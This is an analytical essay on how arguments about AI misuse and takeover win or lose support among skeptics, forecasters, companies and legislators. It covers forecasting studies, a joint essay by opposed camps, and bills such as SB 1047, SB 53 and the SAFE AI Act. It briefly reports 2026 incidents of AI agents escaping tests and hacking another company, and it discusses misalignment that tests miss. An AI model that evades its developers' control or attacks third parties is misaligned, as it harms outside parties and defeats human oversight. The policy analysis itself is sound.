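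The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment, while the skeptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The misuse argument concerns one of the subjects that would change these skeptics' minds, and the misuse trials produce the kind of evidence they respect. But the argument also has several steps, so a skeptic who distrusts long arguments has reason to distrust it too until someone tests those steps.

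Another highly informative crux was whether a participant's peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think it was informative mostly because people expect their peers to do so only in response to surprising new facts. A campaigner who convinces one respected skeptic may therefore win over others who never examined the argument.

### Different forecasts and similar policies

The two groups disagreed less when the question covered more outcomes and a longer period. The medians of 40% and 30% were for a list of outcomes that included extinction (whether an AI system intended it or a person caused it by misusing AI), a 50% drop in population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The skeptics' estimate was about 250 times as high on this broader question, while the concerned group's only doubled.

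The groups still disagreed about timing. The concerned participants expected most of the danger before 2100, while the skeptics thought it was spread more evenly over the thousand years. A legislator deciding whether to license AI companies next year would get conflicting advice from them. The question also both extended the deadline and added new outcomes, so we can't tell which change did more to bring the groups closer.

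Some skeptics didn't think they needed a higher estimate of the risk to support action. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high. If most skeptics think this way, advocates don't have to convince them that the risk is anywhere near 20%.

These are selected remarks, though, and the skeptics' median estimate was 0.12%. A 0.12% chance of killing 8 billion people is still an expected loss of almost 10 million lives. But the size of a risk doesn't determine which policy is right, so the remarks are best read as support for doing something, rather than for a particular policy. Someone who puts the chance at 1% may support better testing and still oppose a ban on advanced AI, because a ban has greater downsides and may fail.

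The study had only 22 participants, whom the organizers chose because they disagreed, so we can't infer from it how most skeptics would respond to weeks of argument. It does show that patient, well-informed people can understand a long argument, discuss it for dozens of hours and remain unconvinced.

### Which premises people dispute

A podcast can include more speakers than a debate among 22 people, but they seldom answer one another directly. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) analyzed 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent figures in AI. Two language models separately reconstructed each speaker's argument as a list of premises, and a third compared their lists and settled on one. The models also added unstated premises that the argument seemed to need. The researchers collected 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects.

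About 96% of the arguments depended on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, presumably because they thought everyone accepted them. An audience therefore usually hears fewer premises than an argument needs.

Optimistic arguments were about one premise shorter than pessimistic ones, after adjusting for the topic and the speaker's profession and gender. Most arguments had 5 to 10 premises, so a difference this small is unlikely to explain why anyone sides with the optimists.

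Two of the arguments show that such a count can mean little. The models listed 12 premises for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who rejects predictions of AI doom, and 31 for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence. But Yampolskiy's list includes definitions of three kinds of risk and the claim that the destruction of humanity is bad, none of which lose him supporters. Several other items, such as deception by AI systems and misuse by malicious people, are separate grounds for pessimism, so he could give one up and keep his conclusion. Truong and colleagues trace his disagreement with LeCun to one point. LeCun thinks engineers can control an AI system's behavior through its design, while Yampolskiy thinks such control is impossible for a superintelligence.

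The researchers looked for this kind of starting point in every pairing of an optimistic and a pessimistic argument about extinction. Among 1,072 pairs that disagreed, the first conflict was over these kinds of premises:

| Kind of premise | Share of first conflicts | Share expected from how common the premises are |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 36.9% | 28.0% |
| Forecast | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| Past or present fact | 18.8% | 38.1% |
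| Definition | 17.3% | 3.7% |
| Moral judgment | 1.2% | 15.1% |

(The published shares of first conflicts add up to slightly more than 100%.)

Opponents hardly ever disagree about values, which fits with skeptics saying that a 1% risk was already too high. Definitions caused almost five times as many conflicts as their number would suggest. This gives some support to the complaint in Transformer that people dismiss AGI because they can't agree on what it is.

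An advocate can avoid a dispute over definitions by leaving AGI out of the argument, but disputes about causes are harder to avoid. Truong and colleagues grouped these into 12 themes and found that most were ultimately about whether AI is something people design or something that emerges from training in ways nobody can foresee. One of the three largest themes was whether the danger comes from people misusing AI or from advanced AI itself. Speakers on the podcast treated the misuse and takeover arguments as rivals at least some of the time. A skeptic who says the real danger is bad people may mean it as a reason not to worry about takeover.

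The 1,072 pairs come from only 69 arguments, each appearing in dozens of pairs, so a few unusual speakers could have shaped the results. The analysis also used language models to infer what the speakers had left unsaid. The three models agreed at least 75% of the time, but they could have made the same mistakes.

### Neither side has the better record

The collaboration grew out of a larger 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. If debate doesn't settle the matter, then, overall accuracy so far doesn't help an outsider decide which side to trust.

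Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress. According to *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online reference page in the You On AI Field Guide, the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to the benchmark results that AI systems later achieved.

This counts against the skeptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly, at least as a guide to what AI can do, and should make them expect powerful AI sooner. But the skeptics in the collaboration already gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so an earlier date removes little of their disagreement with the concerned group. It matters more to their disagreement about when AI will replace humans as the main force in the world, where the two groups' expected dates are 405 years apart. The skeptics were presumably counting on a long period for people to adapt, and if powerful AI arrives early, that period begins before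 institutions are ready.

### A joint essay by two opposed camps

In July 2025, Georgetown's CSET hosted a workshop where people with opposed views of AI spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who attended, then brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, and drafted an essay from their conversations. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had worked on "AI 2027", a widely read scenario of April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people.

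They all revised the draft until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The result appeared in November 2025 as Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It has eleven points:

| Point of agreement | Kind |
|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Forecast |
| 2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be a normal technology | Conditional forecast |
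| 3. AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | Forecast |
| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | Forecast |
| 5. AI will be at least as important as the internet | Forecast |
| 6. Alignment is unsolved | Judgment about the present, with advice |
| 7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems | Policy |
| 8. Transparency, audits and incident reports are beneficial | Policy |
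| 9. Governments need the expertise to follow the AI industry | Policy |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Judgment about policy |
| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should watch for one | Policy |

"Strong AGI" here means systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply.

None of the eleven points of agreement is about misuse by terrorists or hackers, though the authors mention in passing that AI can help defend against cyberattacks. Much of the agreement is about misalignment, the subject of the takeover argument. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of risks, agreed that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests don't detect. They also agreed that nobody should give a system enough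 power to cause a catastrophe if it turns out to be misaligned.

The skeptics could accept these premises because they reject a later one. They expect institutions to withhold power from systems that haven't earned trust, so they can admit that alignment is unsolved without expecting a takeover. AI 2027 accepts the same advice because it predicts that AI companies will ignore it. People who want skeptics' support may therefore still be able to use parts of the takeover argument, by looking for premises that skeptics already hold and policies that follow from those premises alone.

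Some of the points are easy to agree on because they are weak claims. Almost anyone who thinks AI matters at all can accept that it will be as important as the internet. The two camps overlapped only narrowly on the fourth point, that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, so they could "only barely" agree, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

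### How the joint forecasts fared in 2026

The authors jointly expected that in early 2029, AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently. In 2026, AI systems proved major theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

The forecast was wrong as most readers would have understood it. It made no exception for mathematics, and a proof of a famous open problem is a new discovery by any ordinary standard. A defender could say that mathematics isn't laboratory science and that people chose which problems to work on. Narayanan and Kapoor may yet be right if they meant that AI couldn't run a whole research program by itself, and their own tests in 2026 suggested that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended research well.

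This error matters for how much we trust agreement between opponents. The authors disagreed about almost everything in the long run, yet the forecast they shared failed within about a year. They seem to have shared a mistaken assumption, probably that AI would become generally reliable before it could make discoveries. AI can prove a hard theorem and still be unreliable elsewhere. Mathematics also suits a system that often fails and can try again, because researchers can check a proof without building anything.

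Their other forecasts did better or are still open. By late 2026, AI systems had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025, as the authors expected. However, the most specific version of this forecast said only that it was *possible* for AI to match the best people on every benchmark in certain technical reports by 2027 or 2028. Such a weak claim is hard to get wrong. High scores also don't settle the main dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that a system could beat people on a programming test without being able to replace programmers.

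The authors also wrote that until strong AGI arrives, AI will mostly be a tool that can't operate autonomously for long. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests and hacked another company make this look doubtful too, although the authors could defend the claim because "long" is vague. They also guessed that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029, which is three years away.

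Forecast dates for AGI have moved back and forth. In April 2025, the medians were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. By November they had moved two to four years later, partly because of events and partly because of an improved forecasting model. In his 2026 conversation with Ege Erdil, Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is close to the essay's definition of strong AGI, so he no longer seems to hold the fourth point of agreement, that strong AGI will probably arrive later.

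Most of the policy points didn't depend on any of these forecasts. Auditors can find problems, and whistleblowers can report them, whether AI makes its first discovery in 2026 or 2036. Faster progress gives governments more reason to build expertise and to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, but less time to do both. The rule against letting AI control critical systems applies to current AI. AI 2027 accepts that it might make sense to hand over important decisions one day, after developers have rigorously shown that a system is safe, so in its view the rule depends on the state of safety research.

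Two points of agreement depend more on timing. The Asterisk essay endorses the spread of AI through the economy but expects it to be gradual, as each industry becomes convinced that the systems are reliable. If companies start handing work to AI faster than they can check it, the two camps may no longer agree that its spread is good.

The agreement about alignment is also likely to weaken as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controls other than alignment can limit the damage from a misaligned system. AI 2027 accepts this for weak systems but predicts that those controls will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. The camps can support the same controls today, but they will disagree about whether controls are enough once very capable systems arrive.

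The authors said they were working together on measurements that could show early which of the two futures is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor had already acknowledged that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, though they doubt that this would lead to superintelligence.

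## Statements, bills and laws

The joint essay committed its authors only to the opinions in it. Open letters, declarations and bills usually contain demands, and there is a record of who supported and opposed them. That record can't show why anyone signed, because nobody varied one feature of a text while keeping the rest the same. But it covers legislators, heads of government and AI companies, none of whom have taken part in the experiments.

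### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted a short text that would open up discussion and make it common knowledge that many experts were worried.

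The announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Statement on AI Extinction*, listed the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. One commenter, who had signed the pause letter two months earlier, thought that such a simple statement made it easier to assemble a broad coalition.

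The statement is short, but a signatory still has to believe that AI could cause extinction, that people can reduce the risk, and that the risk belongs in the same class as nuclear war. The text doesn't specify a cause, so one signatory might be thinking of a terrorist with an engineered virus and another of a machine takeover. The organizers were thinking mainly of a takeover. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* treats malicious use as an immediate risk and contrasts it with the threat that future AI systems could pose to human existence.

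Leaving out the cause did not win over Arvind Narayanan, a prominent skeptic who later co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. He replied the next day, with Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They found the phrase "risks from AI" ambiguous but thought it implied an autonomous rogue agent, and they asked about the risks that people pose. They accepted that advances in AI had perhaps made a rogue system more likely, but denied that preventing one was a global priority, because other AI risks were as important and much more urgent.

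Many members of the public who disagreed had a similar objection. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36%, which would be about 9% of the whole public, said that other priorities mattered more, and climate change came up especially often. Whether or not these people believed in AGI, they objected to how the statement ranked AI risk. The organizers could have left the ranking out, but then they would have been asking for very little.

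### A misuse bill that failed

California's Senate Bill 1047 faced opposition in 2024, which is surprising if arguments about misuse win over doubters. Most of the bill's "critical harms" need no AGI: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill also covered crimes causing as much harm that a model commits with little human supervision, and other comparably severe harms.

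Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* names Hinton, Bengio and the Center for AI Safety among the bill's supporters. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it as a threat to innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. The Legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

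In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted that there was a risk but rejected the bill's remedy. He agreed with the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". The bill applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Newsom thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even when they performed basic functions.

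The governor's point about small models resembles the Transformer article's case for taking misuse seriously. If a model needs only to be very good at biology to be dangerous, a law about the biggest general models may not cover it. So the premise that is supposed to persuade AGI skeptics also gave him a reason to veto this bill.

In a reply published by his office, Senator Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms can both be true, since a badly aimed rule can burden harmless uses of large models while missing dangerous small ones. But Newsom did not propose a way to identify those small models. He asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", which suggests that he accepted the possibility of catastrophe more readily than the claim that current models brought it closer.

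Another critic, California's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" but said that this bill would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's position as the global hub of AI. OpenAI made a similar argument in a letter to Wiener and added that the federal government, rather than a state, should regulate frontier models, the most capable ones available.

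At least one critic questioned the risk itself. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents San Jose in Congress, wrote to Wiener that his bill was skewed toward hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. The bill's list of harms doesn't mention extinction. She may have been reacting to the bill's supporters, which included the Center for AI Safety, best known for its sentence about extinction. People can attribute premises to an argument because of who is making it, and careful drafting may not prevent that.

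Stated reasons also aren't always the real ones. A company that expects a law to cost it money has an incentive to praise the goal and attack the details. Still, the opponents could have denied the risk more often if they had thought that would work. Most apparently found it easier to accept the misuse argument's first two premises and dispute the third, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

### A lighter bill that passed

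Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. A comparison of the two final texts shows how little of the change concerned the dangers:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Misuse | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks | Expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction |
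| AI acting without supervision | Serious crimes | Cyberattacks and serious crimes; evading the control of a developer or user |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | More than 10²⁶ calculations to train |
| Main duties of large developers | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models and serious incidents |
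| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeated violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53, which became law, names more dangers than SB 1047, which failed. It includes a model evading human control, a danger that comes from the takeover argument and that SB 1047 did not list by name. SB 53 also kept the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, so Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 can't have been decisive by itself. He may have minded an arbitrary threshold less in SB 53 because less depended on it.

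The duties changed much more. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's requirements that developers take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, which could have exposed them to lawsuits, and that they be able to switch off their models. TheZvi, who supported SB 1047, wrote in the blog post *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That is a fair description of SB 53, but it leaves out duties in SB 1047 that gave companies more reason to fight the bill so hard.

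Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Technology trade groups still opposed it, and OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies meet the state's requirements by complying with federal or European rules. But the campaign against it was much smaller.

SB 53's list of dangers has since appeared in a draft federal bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic gave members of Congress the draft, which would let the government block a model only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm. The draft uses SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the bill could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already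 was. The company and its critics agree about which dangers matter but disagree about what the government should be able to do.

### A call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last at least until there is strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

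The statement doesn't depend on the misuse argument, but its reasons go well beyond a takeover. They include economic obsolescence, losses of freedom and dignity, threats to national security, and extinction. A signatory needs to accept only one of these reasons, but must also think superintelligence is plausible enough to be worth prohibiting. Narayanan and Kapoor find the concept incoherent, so they have little reason to sign.

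The demand is far stronger than anything in SB 1047, yet more than 100,000 people signed. The first to sign included Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon (Donald Trump's former chief strategist), Susan Rice (Barack Obama's former national security adviser) and Prince Harry. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the sentence about extinction, were not on the list at its launch. The obvious difference is that the new statement asked for a ban on something their companies were trying to build, though they could also have come to doubt the danger in the meantime.

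### "Where appropriate"

On November 9, 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The version on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, including Bengio's LawZero. A day later, the Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), listed nine governments and nine companies. It added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and no longer included Sakana AI.

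The text covers both misuse and loss of control. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, growing autonomy and misalignment. A government can sign because it fears an AI takeover or only because it worries about hackers. The drafters won the support of Microsoft and Bahrain without leaving out loss of control, the more disputed danger.

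The obligations are worded more carefully. Developers promise to support independent testing of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The sentence doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. A company could therefore go on doing what it already does and plausibly claim to be keeping its promise.

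The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize, but this commitment has little effect in a country without such standards. They see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents.

In one firmer promise, developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to turn off the models they directly control. OpenAI opposed that bill but signed this declaration. It had other objections to SB 1047, and two eventful years had passed, but a promise in a declaration is also easier to accept than a legal duty because no attorney general can sue a company for breaking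 it.

Even so, the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

Vague language can also put off signatories. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the British government refused to sign the closing statement, saying it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't adequately address national security. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* adds that many observers thought the United States refused partly because of language about diversity and inclusivity. If they were right, the drafters lost an important signature partly over wording that had little to do with whether AI is dangerous.

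### The SAFE AI Act

Ten days after the Paris Call, three members of the US House of Representatives published an outline of a much more demanding law, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. A discussion draft followed in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the Act the strongest of three serious federal bills on frontier AI.

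The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep humans meaningfully involved, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

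The misuse argument supports the testing and the power to block dangerous models, but gives little support to limits on automated research. Liability for unintended actions falls between the misuse and loss-of-control arguments. A model that hacks a company when nobody asked it to has escaped control in a small way, and legislators can want someone to pay for the damage without expecting machines to take over the world.

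The sponsors give different reasons for their bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs, a California Democrat, objects that the AI industry is policing itself while its models are escaping from tests and hacking other firms. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants companies to show that they have "done their homework", and likes that the bill leaves states free to set their own safeguards. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, cites recent incidents and warnings from experts. None mentions terrorists or superintelligence. This looks like one of Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, and the sponsors agree on specific legal powers rather than on a phrase such as "responsible AI".

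So far, though, only three people have agreed, and Maloy is the only Republican among them. Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. Sponsoring a draft is also a weaker commitment than voting for a bill. The sponsors said in November that they were still asking experts for feedback, so they may weaken the text as they look for votes.

### What support seems to follow

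Google and Meta aside, the leading AI companies' responses fit the burdens that the texts would place on them better than they fit the premises:

| Text | Does it name loss of control? | Burden on AI companies | Response of leading companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Not directly | None | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Only as unsupervised crime | Heavy | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed; Anthropic cautiously in favor |
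| SB 53, 2025 | Yes | Light | Anthropic in favor; OpenAI wanted changes |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Yes | A ban on a central goal | The same three heads absent at launch |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Yes | Light | Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed; Google and Meta did not |

Five cases is a very small sample, and anyone who labels a burden heavy or light already knows how the companies responded. Anthropic is also an exception, since it cautiously backed SB 1047, which would have regulated it. By the earlier reasoning about signatures, that support is better evidence than its signature on the Paris Call that the company believed in the risk.

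People who wouldn't have to comply often support much stronger demands. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter asking Senate leaders for mandatory, enforceable safety standards and describing the risks as catastrophic and "plausibly existential". Its signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, none of which builds frontier models. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations support the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks for international limits on AI and lists dangers from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment.

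The statements governments signed don't fit the idea that weaker texts get more signatures either. That same September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). More than twice as many governments signed this call as signed the milder Paris Call. The Paris list was only a day old and still open, so the gap may shrink. But most of the 21 countries have no leading AI company, and mandatory tests would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies.

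Support seems to drop when a demand burdens the person or organization being asked, rather than whenever the demand is strong. Companies can be quite willing to sign commitments that they will enforce themselves. For example, Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes an accord that is only "morally binding".

The two California bills named similar dangers but imposed very different duties, so comparing them is a fair, if rough, test of whether duties affect assent. The comparison doesn't refute the claim that fewer premises win more assent. No equally good pair exists for testing premises, which would take two bills with the same duties, one justified only by misuse and the other only by the danger of an AI takeover. Drafters rarely write such bills because they have no reason to give up an argument that might win another vote.

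### Money, party and the events of 2026

These texts also differ in several other ways. The influence of money is the hardest to separate from the burden on companies, since firms that face expensive duties also have the most reason to lobby. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The state therefore had tax revenue and jobs to protect, and he might have vetoed an equally costly bill however it was justified.

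Newsom and Wiener are both Democrats, so party doesn't explain the veto, but it may matter more in Congress. In June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised version, the FRONTIER Act, would leave stronger state laws alone, and that Obernolte isn't a formal sponsor, though the two are still talking. He might care more about which government regulates AI than about how dangerous it is. But Republicans differ on this too, since Maloy presents states' freedom to go further as an advantage of her own bill.

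SB 53 also had a year of preparation that SB 1047 lacked. When Newsom announced the veto, he said he would work with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts on a better approach, and Wiener drew on their report for the new bill. Some lawmakers may have trusted SB 53 because of that process, regardless of what the bill required of companies.

The biggest change was the summer's incidents with escaped AI agents, which ARI's letter cites. Two of the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors also cite recent incidents. In 2023 a skeptic could call the idea of AI escaping its developers' control pure speculation, but by late 2026 even Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that it had happened on a small scale. The premise that AI systems can act against their developers' wishes had become easier to accept, and so had bills that relied on it. This may explain why the SAFE AI Act could attract a Republican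 sponsor despite including measures that only the takeover argument fully supports.
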